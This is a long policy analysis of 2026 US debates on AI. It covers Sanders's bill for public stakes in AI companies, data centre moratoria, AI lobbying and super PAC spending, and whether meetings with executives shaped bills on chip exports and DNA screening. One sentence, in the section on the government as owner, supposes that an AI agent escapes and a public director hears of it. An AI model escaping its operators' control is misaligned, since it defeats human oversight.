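David Sacks, by then Trump's former AI adviser, opposed the whole idea. He wrote that nationalising AI would "accelerate the corporate-government fusion we're already sliding toward" and could end in a surveillance system like China's. His warning applies most strongly to Sanders's plan. A 5% stake without special powers would not let officials direct what a company built, though they might still favour a company that gave them the stake.

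Anthropic's position is less clear. Sanders's bill lists the company among supporters of a sovereign wealth fund because it had proposed national funds "with stakes in AI". But Anthropic was "sitting it out" when OpenAI's offer to donate shares became public, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026). In his June essay, Dario Amodei preferred to fund income support through taxes and mentioned "universal capital accounts", which would give individuals investments. The bill also lists Elon Musk as a supporter, but in the statement it quotes, he calls for government cheques and does not mention public ownership.

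| Plan | Public's stake | Income for the public | Control for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | 50% of each large AI company | About $1,000 a person, if companies pay large enough dividends | Half the votes, plus directors |
| Altman's reported idea | 5% of each leading company | About a tenth as much from the same companies | Very little without special rights |
| Trump's "partnership" | Not specified in June | Not specified | Not specified |
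| Amodei's options | None required | Income support or individual accounts | None |

### Would the courts allow it?

Opponents could argue that Sanders's tax is a seizure under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that this requirement applied when the government made raisin growers hand over part of their crop. A company made to hand over half its stock could cite that case.

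Sanders would answer that courts rarely treat a tax, even a heavy one, as a taking of property. Labeling his tax an excise, a tax on an activity, also helps him because the Constitution requires Congress to divide a "direct" tax among the states by population, and a tax on simply owning something may count as direct. Dividing this tax by population would be unworkable because a few states are home to most AI companies. The courts have never ruled on a tax like it, so the result is hard to predict. But Sanders makes it look less like an ordinary tax when he presents it as a way to take control.

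The commission has its own legal problems. Under the bill, the president could remove members only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court struck down the same protection for the head of the consumer finance bureau in 2020, and in 2025 it let Trump remove members of two independent boards while they challenged their removal in court. The Constitution also gives the president the power to nominate officials, so a court might reject the requirement to choose from congressional lists. If judges struck down both safeguards but upheld the tax, the president could control half the votes in every major American AI company.

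### Would people still invest?

Under the tax, existing shareholders would lose half their holdings, and whenever a company later issued new stock, it would have to give the fund a matching share. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, already half public, sells $10 billion of new stock. The new investors get about 9% and the fund stays at 50%, so the earlier private owners drop from 50% to about 41%. Without the matching rule, they would drop to about 45%. The rule would also cover stock given to employees, which many AI companies use to compete for researchers.

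Start-ups would face a sudden penalty for growing. A company with AI sales of $199 million would owe nothing, but one with $201 million would owe half its stock. Investors might still back a company they expected to be worth $100 billion, since half of that is a large return, but less promising companies would either struggle to raise money or try to stay below the threshold. Sanders could reduce this penalty by starting with a small percentage that rose with sales.

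The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, pointed out that the bill would also override the board and shareholder votes that companies usually need before issuing stock. Investors rely on those votes to protect themselves, and might worry that Congress would pass more laws like it.

### The government as owner and regulator

A government that owned half of OpenAI would gain when the company's value rose and lose when a regulator restricted its products. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warned that this would give the government an incentive to keep the companies from failing. Sanders's bill bars its fund from bailing them out, but a future Congress could do so with other money.

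The yearly payments might create a similar incentive among voters. By Sanders's figures, a safety rule that reduced AI companies' value by 10% would cut each person's payment by about $100. Politicians who supported the rule would have to defend that loss to voters who couldn't see the disaster it had prevented.

Smaller stakes raise this problem too. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted that a 5% stake could conflict with regulation. Ethan Zuckerman suggested in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic might want public stakes as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own losses.

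In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argued that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. Ownership can also give officials information that a regulator would have to demand. For example, a public director at OpenAI might learn of an escaped AI agent by the next board meeting.

But Sanders's commission would not face some of the limits on an ordinary regulator, such as the hearings and court review in the July FRONTIER Act. It could press a company's board to withdraw a model, and nobody could challenge the board's decision for putting the commission's goals first. If Congress kept the safety rules in a separate law, companies would have more protection and the public would have a clearer record.

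### Would the commission represent the public?

Sanders wrote that "workers, parents, teachers, artists, scientists" should decide the future of AI. His bill would leave the decisions to a commission of seven presidential appointees, only one of whom would represent labour. People could influence the commission through their votes for president and Congress, much as they influence the Federal Reserve, but it would not have to consult them before voting.

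The commission might also be more partisan than Sanders's office suggests. A summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* says the nominees come from a "bipartisan" list, but the bill does not require either leader to name people from both parties. Democrats will lead both chambers from January 2027, so they would write both lists and Trump would choose from them. If one party held the presidency and Congress, it would control every step, limited only by the rule that at least three members come from outside that party.

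The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, which would help the public judge it afterwards. It would also have to report each year on the positions taken by commissioners who sit on company boards. But the bill forbids commissioners to sit on those boards, so the report might leave out the directors who represent the public. Sanders could easily fix that drafting error and also require the commission to take public comments before major votes.

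### A halt to new data centres

Sanders has also proposed stopping companies from building data centres until Congress protects the public. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on 25 March, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version on 24 June with nine other Democrats. By August it had 15 sponsors, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

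The U.S. Senate's moratorium text would stop both new construction and upgrades to existing AI data centres. To lift the halt, Congress would have to pass laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent job displacement and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment;
- let affected communities approve or reject each project;
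- deny data centres subsidies and require union jobs.

The bill sets no end date for the moratorium. Normally a minority of senators can protect AI companies by blocking regulation, but under a moratorium the companies would need Congress to act before they could build. That would give them a strong reason to accept rules they now oppose. However, Congress might never agree on such a long list of rules, and the halt would continue.

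To answer the argument that companies would build abroad instead, Sanders's bill would ban exports of chips and other hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. That would slow construction in countries that depend on American chips, but it would have less effect in China, which makes some of its own.

Support for a moratorium has grown, though from a small base. *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the House Energy and Commerce Committee would soon vote on data centre energy bills but not on a moratorium. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, had just endorsed one. He warned that data centres could use more than 15% of US electricity by 2030 (Office of Rep. Frank Pallone, *Pallone Supports National AI Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). Techstrong.it reported that Kathy Castor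 of Florida, the leading Democrat on the subcommittee considering the energy bills, disagreed with him.

By late July Pallone was using the moratorium more as a threat. Siegel (2026) described Pallone's position as a choice between guardrails and a halt to construction in *Pallone plots data center crackdown*. On 17 November, after the election, Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, other members and two newly elected Democrats called for a national halt, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

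Pallone and McGovern matter more than the number of sponsors suggests. Pallone is in line to chair the committee that received the House bill, and McGovern is the senior Democrat on the Rules Committee. They could help bring a moratorium to the House floor, but it would still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. The proposal is probably most useful as pressure for a narrower law, which is the use Pallone described.

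Some Republicans might support such a law. Josh Hawley told the Associated Press that Congress should allow no further data centre development until companies agree to pay for their own electricity, grids and water. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, have signed a White House pledge to cover their energy costs. But in a survey cited by Broadband Breakfast's *Pallone Backs National Moratorium on AI Data Centers*, 75% of adults lacked confidence that developers would pay for the infrastructure they need.

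### Local consent

States and towns have acted without waiting for Congress. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on large data centres, but Gov. Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. In July, Gov. Kathy Hochul made New York the first state with a moratorium, according to Washington Examiner's *House Republicans just fell for the Left’s AI trap* (2026), an opinion article opposed to the idea.

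Local consent is the most direct form of public say in these proposals, because residents or their councils decide on a specific project. Sanders's moratorium bill would make local consent a condition of future building, but it leaves open which communities count as affected and how they would decide. Those details matter because a data centre affects people outside the town where it is built. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* explains that one new data centre can raise bills for every customer in a utility's region. It also describes a project that moved across the state line after opposition in Memphis, though Memphis residents still breathed the same air. A regional vote or a national minimum standard would address these wider effects better than a veto for each town.

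A local veto also covers only the data center itself. Residents can object to noise, water use and higher bills, but they cannot decide whether the company using it releases a dangerous model or replaces its customers' staff. If enough places refused data centers, AI development would slow, though the reasons might have little to do with AI's risks.

### Workers and public comment

Workers could get a say through company boards. In 2018 Sen. Elizabeth Warren proposed letting employees elect at least 40% of the directors at very large American companies. At an AI developer, such directors might protect staff who raise safety concerns. But the developer's employees are mostly well-paid engineers, and the people most exposed to its products work elsewhere. A call-centre worker would gain more from a say in how her own employer uses AI, through a union contract or a labour council like the one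 in Mark Kelly's bill.

Public consultation requires the least new law. Federal agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and consider comments on them, so if Congress told the Commerce Department to write standards for AI developers, anyone could respond. Most people can't afford the lawyers and engineers that companies can hire to write detailed comments. Congress could narrow that gap by requiring hearings outside Washington and paying for independent experts to advise the groups that take part. The agency would still make the final decision, but it would have to answer the main objections in writing, which neither Sanders's commission nor a company's board would have to do.

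## Does the industry's money buy access or votes?

Donors probably find it easier than other people to meet members of Congress and their senior aides, but there is much less evidence that their money changes how members vote. The largest AI network spent most of its 2026 general-election money in safe seats. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI debate lost.

### What lobbying reports show

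*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, more than any other big technology company. The latest separate totals for the other companies cover earlier periods, so the table also gives a quarterly average. The half-year figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of *Financial Times* reporting, and Nvidia's from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

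| Company | Latest total | Average per quarter | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million, July–September 2026 | $5.9 million | $5.8 million in the same quarter of 2025 |
| Google | About $6.5 million, January–June 2026 | $3.3 million | Little change from earlier years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million, January–June 2026 | $2.5 million | Little change from earlier years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million, January–June 2026 | $1.8 million | Nearly tripled |
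| OpenAI | $2.22 million, January–June 2026 | $1.1 million | Nearly doubled |
| Nvidia | $1.4 million, October–December 2025 | $1.4 million | $1.9 million in the previous quarter |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO. POGO's percentages imply a total of about $4.7 million for the third quarter of 2025, while the company figures Axios reported add up to about $3.8 million, so the two seem to count spending differently.

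The bigger companies' lobbying totals cover much more than AI. Meta and Google also lobby on privacy, trade, copyright and children's online safety, whereas Anthropic probably spends nearly all its lobbying money on AI. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) found that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Lobbyists do not have to divide a fee among subjects, so that total may include work on other issues.

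Lobbying reports list the issues lobbied on and the government bodies contacted, but not the individual members of Congress. In the second quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and met lawmakers in both chambers and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

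Companies don't have to say in their lobbying reports whether they supported a bill. People must register as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for a client over three months, so a chief executive can meet several senators without being named in any report. The reported lobbying totals also exclude advertising, research grants and election spending. AI companies and their leaders spend far more on elections than on lobbying.

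### Who pays for the super PACs

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, together gave $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The Brockmans' gift was 11 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in the first half of 2026.

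Public First, the main network on the other side, wants stronger safeguards. Its leaders include Brad Carson, who also heads Americans for Responsible Innovation. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) said that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate. That restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers the group's educational work leaves it freer to raise other money for elections. Dario Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

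Meta has concentrated its political spending on the states. It funds super PACs aimed at AI policy in Texas and California, and joins Google in backing another for California's legislative races, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026). *The New York Times* reported in February that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state politics. This spending affects Congress indirectly, since companies have less need for Congress to override state AI laws if states pass fewer of them.

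| Group | Main funders | How it reaches each party |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Think Big supports Democrats; American Mission supports Republicans |
| Public First | Anthropic (the nonprofit only), Amodei and others | Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats; Defending Our Values supports Republicans |
| Meta's committees | Meta, with Google in one case | State candidates |
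| AnthroPAC | Anthropic employees, up to $5,000 each a year | Direct gifts to candidates of both parties |

AnthroPAC is an ordinary political action committee, so unlike a super PAC, it can give money directly to candidates, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

By late October, the groups opposed to strict regulation had spent $18.5 million supporting Republicans and $11 million supporting Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). Groups more sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and under $1 million attacking Democrats.

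### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. In November 2025 Leading the Future promised to stop him from winning a House seat in Manhattan. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* described this as "payback" for his work on the law.

Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary. Groups that supported him spent $19 million, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Estimates of Public First's share of that range from $12 million to $15 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who led 39% to 35% when the race was called (Jewish Insider, *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race*, 2026).

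Leading the Future probably did not buy the result, because Bores's supporters outspent his attackers by more than two to one and he still lost. Lasher also had endorsements from the retiring congressman and New York's governor, forecasters expected him to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting him, as Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) reported in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat*.

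The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which favours regulation, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). But Calvin has an interest in crediting the attacks, and little-known candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn who they are. The $19 million of support would also have helped.

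Researchers cannot use the result of one election to separate the effects of attacks, supporting advertisements and endorsements. To measure the effect of the attacks, they would need to know how similar voters behaved without seeing them. A campaign could send attack leaflets to a random sample of households, then survey both those households and others that received none.

Leading the Future gained little in policy even if its advertisements cost Bores the seat. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centres. He told both companies on election night that he would not be "taking my cues from either of you". Dean Ball, whom OpenAI had hired to run long-term strategy, suggested that the network might have done better to support Bores.

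The spending could still have worked as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who heads the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said these committees spend partly to send "a signal". Election results would not reveal that influence, because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of an $8 million campaign may never tell anyone why. But Politico reported that Leading the Future was unlikely to repeat such an attack, which would weaken the threat. Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" and a "strategic victory" for supporters of regulation, a description Kovacevich dismissed as spin.

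### The November results

By July 2026, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First had won ten of its 11 races, according to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. These records may overstate the committees' influence, because a committee can get a high win rate by backing favourites.

Fairshake is the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC and a model for Leading the Future. White (2026) showed in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only ten of 18 competitive ones.

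The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the election cycle, most of it before the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Several of the closest races went badly for Republicans backed by AI money.

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from American Mission and a pro-data-centre group | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
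| Nebraska, Senate | About $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First's network | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
| Florida's 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future's network; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First's | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future's network | Conceded while trailing, 45.7% to 51.5% |

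Graham's opponent used the support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures on the same day. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) linked anger over data centres to Democratic victories.

But Republicans lost heavily across the country, including in places where no AI group spent money, so the results don't prove that the money backfired in Republican races or that it worked against Bores.

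Sherrod Brown's 2024 and 2026 Senate races in Ohio show how misleading a single result can be about the effect of campaign spending. Crypto groups spent about $40 million against Brown, a Democrat, in 2024, and Fairshake took credit when he lost. They spent $64 million to keep him out in 2026, but he beat Jon Husted. Republicans did well in Ohio in 2024 and very badly in 2026.

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom people voted for in general elections. They found more effect in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. If the same holds for AI money, Leading the Future had a better chance of influencing voters in Manhattan's June primary than in South Carolina's November general election.

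Stan reported that by October Sam Altman had concluded that AI money in politics was clearly not working. After the election, Leading the Future still had just over $20 million that it could spend on the next one.

### Do donors get more meetings?

The best evidence on access comes from another experiment by Kalla and Broockman (2016), *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local supporters about a bill. All the supporters were political donors, but the group revealed this only to 64 offices chosen at random. It told the other 127 that the supporters were constituents.

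When an office knew it would be meeting donors, the member or a senior aide took part 18.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for other offices. The member or chief of staff, the top aide, took part 12.5% of the time when the office knew and 2.4% when it didn't. Because the group chose at random which offices to tell, the word "donors" probably caused the difference. The numbers are small, though, with about 12 senior meetings among the offices that were told and seven among the others.

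Altman and Amodei could probably get meetings without donating, because members want to know what OpenAI and Anthropic are building. Donations may do more to help a trade group or a lesser-known investor get a meeting. The experiment also did not test whether a meeting changed a member's position.

Most research has found that campaign contributions have weak effects on votes. In *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (2003), Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to have the opposite effect from the one donors wanted. Donors often support members who already agree with them, so even a strong link between money and votes would not prove that the money influenced the votes.

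But a study of recorded votes would miss most of what has happened to AI bills, since few have reached a vote. In *Buying Time* (1990), Richard Hall and Frank Wayman looked at an earlier stage, when bills were in three House committees, and found that contributions were associated with more work by members who already sympathized with the donors. On AI, that work might include drafting an amendment or pressing the chair for a markup, which could be worth more to a company than one floor vote.

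*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues, 2024), the main interview study on AI, looked at influence more broadly, drawing on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. In 15 interviews, the experts identified agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider. They raised advocacy, including lobbying, in 13 and influence over academic research in ten. They worried most about missing or weak regulation, and about rules that favor some goals too heavily over others.

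The study shows which channels knowledgeable people were watching, but it cannot measure how well any channel worked. Wei and colleagues also did their interviews before Leading the Future existed. If agenda-setting is the main channel, a company may gain more by supplying the first draft of a bill than by helping to elect the member who introduces it.

### Shutting out rivals or preventing rules

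Some critics say the companies want rules that shut out rivals, a charge David Sacks makes against Anthropic. He has also accused the company of hiring liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

Anthropic (2026) replied that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency laws should cover only developers of the most powerful models. Amodei (2025) had earlier argued, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, that Anthropic has no reason to harm start-ups because they are among its most important customers. This argument is less convincing for start-ups that want to compete with Claude rather than buy it.

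The other charge is that the industry spends to avoid binding rules altogether. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, described super PACs with ties to OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz as spending to block state rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. Bores compared Leading the Future's $100 million to a venture capital investment whose returns "could be trillions", according to NOTUS. Josh Vlasto, who co-founded the network, said it supports candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". OpenAI's position is separate from its president's donations. Politico reported in June that the company had begun to support mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, although Altman did not commit to them when speaking to reporters in July.

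Different evidence would support each charge:

| Evidence | Would suggest shutting out rivals | Would suggest preventing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a company asks for in a bill | Costly duties for smaller developers | Weaker duties for everyone, or thresholds that exempt the company itself |
| Kind of law it supports | Licences that existing developers can get easily | Voluntary standards, or a weak federal law that overrides state ones |
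| Politicians it helps or attacks | Help for sponsors of licensing | Attacks on sponsors of any binding law |
| What happens after a law passes | Fewer new developers | Little change in how companies test and release models |

On the public record, the case against Leading the Future is stronger. The RAISE Act puts its main duties on large developers and does not require a licence, so the attack on its co-author did little for small firms. The network could answer that it objects to separate state laws, not to regulation, and could support that answer by spending as heavily to help the sponsors of a binding federal law.

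Anthropic's record doesn't fit Sacks's charge well. It has supported state laws whose heaviest duties fall on companies of its own size. Valerie Foushee, who received more than $1 million in support from groups sceptical of AI, is a sponsor of a bill to tax AI companies' revenue. But Anthropic's leaked October draft gives some support to the charge of preventing rules. In July the company wrote that governments should ultimately be able to block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe, but the draft would have denied states that power.

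A company can also support regulation because it believes its technology is dangerous. The strongest sign of this motive would be support for a rule that cost the company more than it cost its rivals. Outsiders learn about such choices mainly from leaks and public statements. Congress could make them easier to check by requiring lobbying reports to include a company's position on each bill and the changes it requested.

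## Do the meetings change what Congress does?

Meetings between AI companies and lawmakers have probably done more to help members with bills they already wanted than to change their minds. In two well-documented cases from 2026, on chip exports and synthetic DNA, members were already working on legislation before company leaders publicly pressed for it. The clearest sign of a company getting its way came in 2025, when Nvidia successfully lobbied against a measure the Senate had passed.

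### What would count as influence

Companies often ask for meetings because a bill is already in progress, so a bill that follows a meeting does not necessarily show influence. Timing is more useful for ruling influence out, since a meeting in February cannot have produced a bill that members wrote in January.

A bill's wording is better evidence of a company's influence. If a company asks for an unusual threshold and it appears in the next draft, someone probably copied it. But outsiders seldom see what a company asked for. The public learned of Anthropic's draft federal bill only because someone leaked it. Companies and members of Congress also borrow from the same texts, such as California's frontier law, so their drafts can match even if neither copied the other.

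Members can explain their own decisions, but few want to say that a company changed their mind. Richard Blumenthal came close to saying so in 2023, when he endorsed a regulatory agency two months after Sam Altman proposed one. This is still one of the better possible examples of an AI executive persuading a member, but the licensing plan never reached a vote.

The hardest question is what Congress would have done without the meetings. Nobody has tested this experimentally for AI bills, so the best substitute is to compare similar bills from different years.

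### Lobbying as help for allies

Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. Members of Congress have too little time and too few staff to pursue everything they care about. A lobbyist can supply research, draft text and news about how colleagues will vote, which lets a friendly office get more done.

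Suppose, to simplify, that a senator's office has 100 hours a month to divide between chip exports and jobs, and that each step forward on either issue takes ten hours. An even split gives five steps on each. If a company's experts do half the work on chips, each of those steps takes the office only five hours. The same split then gives ten steps on chips and still five on jobs, although the senator cares no more about chips than before. A senator who opposed chip controls would have no use for the help.

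Other theories predict different meetings and different results.

| Theory | What the company offers | Whom it should meet | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | Donations or other favours | Members whose votes it needs | A member acts against an earlier position |
| Persuasion | Information and arguments | Undecided members | A member changes position and can say why |
| Subsidy | Research, drafts and political intelligence | Allies, especially on the right committee | A member does more on something he or she already supported |

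The subsidy theory explains why companies spend so much time with lawmakers who already agree with them, which would be wasteful if they were trying to change votes. David Austen-Smith and John Wright argued in *Counteractive Lobbying* (1994) that groups also lobby their supporters to stop opponents from winning them over. Both explanations could apply to Dario Amodei, who was arguing for strict chip controls while Jensen Huang argued against them.

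Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen reported in *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012) that lobbyists who had once worked for a senator brought in 24% less revenue after that senator left office. Their expertise had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection, which fits the subsidy theory less well.

If the subsidy theory is right, companies can affect what Congress works on without changing anyone's opinion. A senator who wants chip controls can get free help from Anthropic's engineers. A senator who wants wage insurance has allies too, but people who have lost their jobs don't have policy staff who can help.

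### Amodei's February meetings and the chip bill

Amodei met with senators twice on 10 February 2026. He had a closed-door session with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls, according to Rabello's *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday* (2026). Amodei also met one-on-one with Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat. A source told Birnbaum (*Anthropic CEO Amodei to Meet With Sen. Warren on Tuesday*, 2026) that they would discuss export controls and AI regulation.

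After meeting with Amodei, Warren told reporters that she would introduce a bill with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, to ban sales of certain AI chips to China. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* linked the announcement to his visit, but Warren called the bill a "re-work" of Banks's earlier GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies fill American orders before selling to China. The new bill was also to be the Senate version of the AI Overwatch Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved in January over the objections of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser.

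The main ideas were therefore months old when Amodei arrived, and a House committee had already voted on one version. He may have contributed earlier, since Anthropic's leaders had pressed lawmakers for export controls in September 2025, but no public evidence connects those leaders to the text. Warren said only that she and Amodei had "a good conversation" about keeping advanced chips in the United States. The meeting fits the subsidy theory best, because Warren already agreed with Amodei, and the head of a leading American AI company could help her answer Nvidia's claim that export limits hurt the country.

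The Republican meeting is a better test of persuasion because the senators there had more varied views. Mike Rounds of South Dakota took neither side afterwards, saying that Amodei and Huang differed on chip sales but both wanted American leadership in AI. Thom Tillis of North Carolina said Amodei believed that if Congress overrode state AI laws, "there has to be something to follow it", and added, "I think he's right." In July 2025 Tillis had been the only senator to vote to keep a ban on state AI rules that came with no federal safety rules. Amodei may have changed Tillis's mind, or Tillis may have wanted a federal replacement all along.

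Banks announced in July that the Overwatch Act was in the Senate's annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). That did not guarantee it would become law. The GAIN AI Act also passed the Senate, in 2025, but Nvidia then led a lobbying effort, with White House support, that got it removed from the final defence package.

In November 2026 a ban on exporting very powerful chips was still only proposed, in a package of amendments to the Senate's defence bill, according to Mollenkamp's *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (2026). By then both parties were demanding answers about Huang's relationship with an executive suspected of spying for China. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Banking Committee, approved the export measures shortly before he led Huang's public hearing on 3 December. His approval let negotiators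 add them to the defence bill.

By 9 December the House's final version of that bill contained the Overwatch Act and two other export measures, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The Overwatch Act would keep Trump's ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern" in place for at least 18 months. Before licensing exports of less advanced AI chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sales would not reduce American supply or give unauthorised users remote access to the chips.

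Those terms differ somewhat from the earlier ones. The House version approved in January had a two-year ban, and Axios reported that the legislation would give Congress some power to block exports. Banks's summary, in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026), lists the certification but not that power. Banks also presented the measure as reinforcing Trump's policy, which probably made it easier for the White House to accept.

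Banks said Huang's hearing had "made the case" for passing the legislation now, IANS reported in *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). The hearing helps explain why nobody removed the bill from the senators' defence package this time, but it cannot explain why they put it there five months earlier.

The 2025 and 2026 bills are roughly comparable because both dealt with chip exports, and Banks led both and tried to pass them through the defence bill. Anthropic lobbied for export controls in both years, so its lobbying cannot easily explain why the first bill failed and the second got much further. Nvidia's loss of credibility and the 2026 bill's closer fit with Trump's policy are better explanations.

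### The letter on biological weapons

On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Laboratories routinely buy DNA online for research and vaccines, but someone could use it to build a dangerous virus. Two think tanks, the conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) and the Institute for Progress, organised the letter, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (2026).

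The signatories called the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed" but argued that AI was improving so quickly that a lack of expertise might soon stop fewer attackers. This was more cautious than the forecast Amodei gave senators in 2023. That forecast covered the next two to three years, a period that had almost ended when he signed the letter.

In FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the signatories called for sellers to check both the DNA sequence and the customer before shipping an order. They also wanted sellers to keep records so that investigators could trace any threat that slipped through.

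Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, had introduced a bill to require most of this on 29 January, four months before the letter. Under the U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), the commerce secretary would have a year to write rules for companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it. The bill would work in several steps:

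1. The secretary would publish and regularly update a list of dangerous sequences.
2. Sellers would compare each order with the list and verify the customer's identity and legitimacy.
3. Sellers would submit information on suspicious orders to a shared system, which could detect someone buying parts of a dangerous sequence from different companies.
4. Auditors would test sellers at random intervals, and a seller that kept failing could lose its certification.
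5. A company that broke the screening rules could owe up to $750,000, and an individual up to $500,000.

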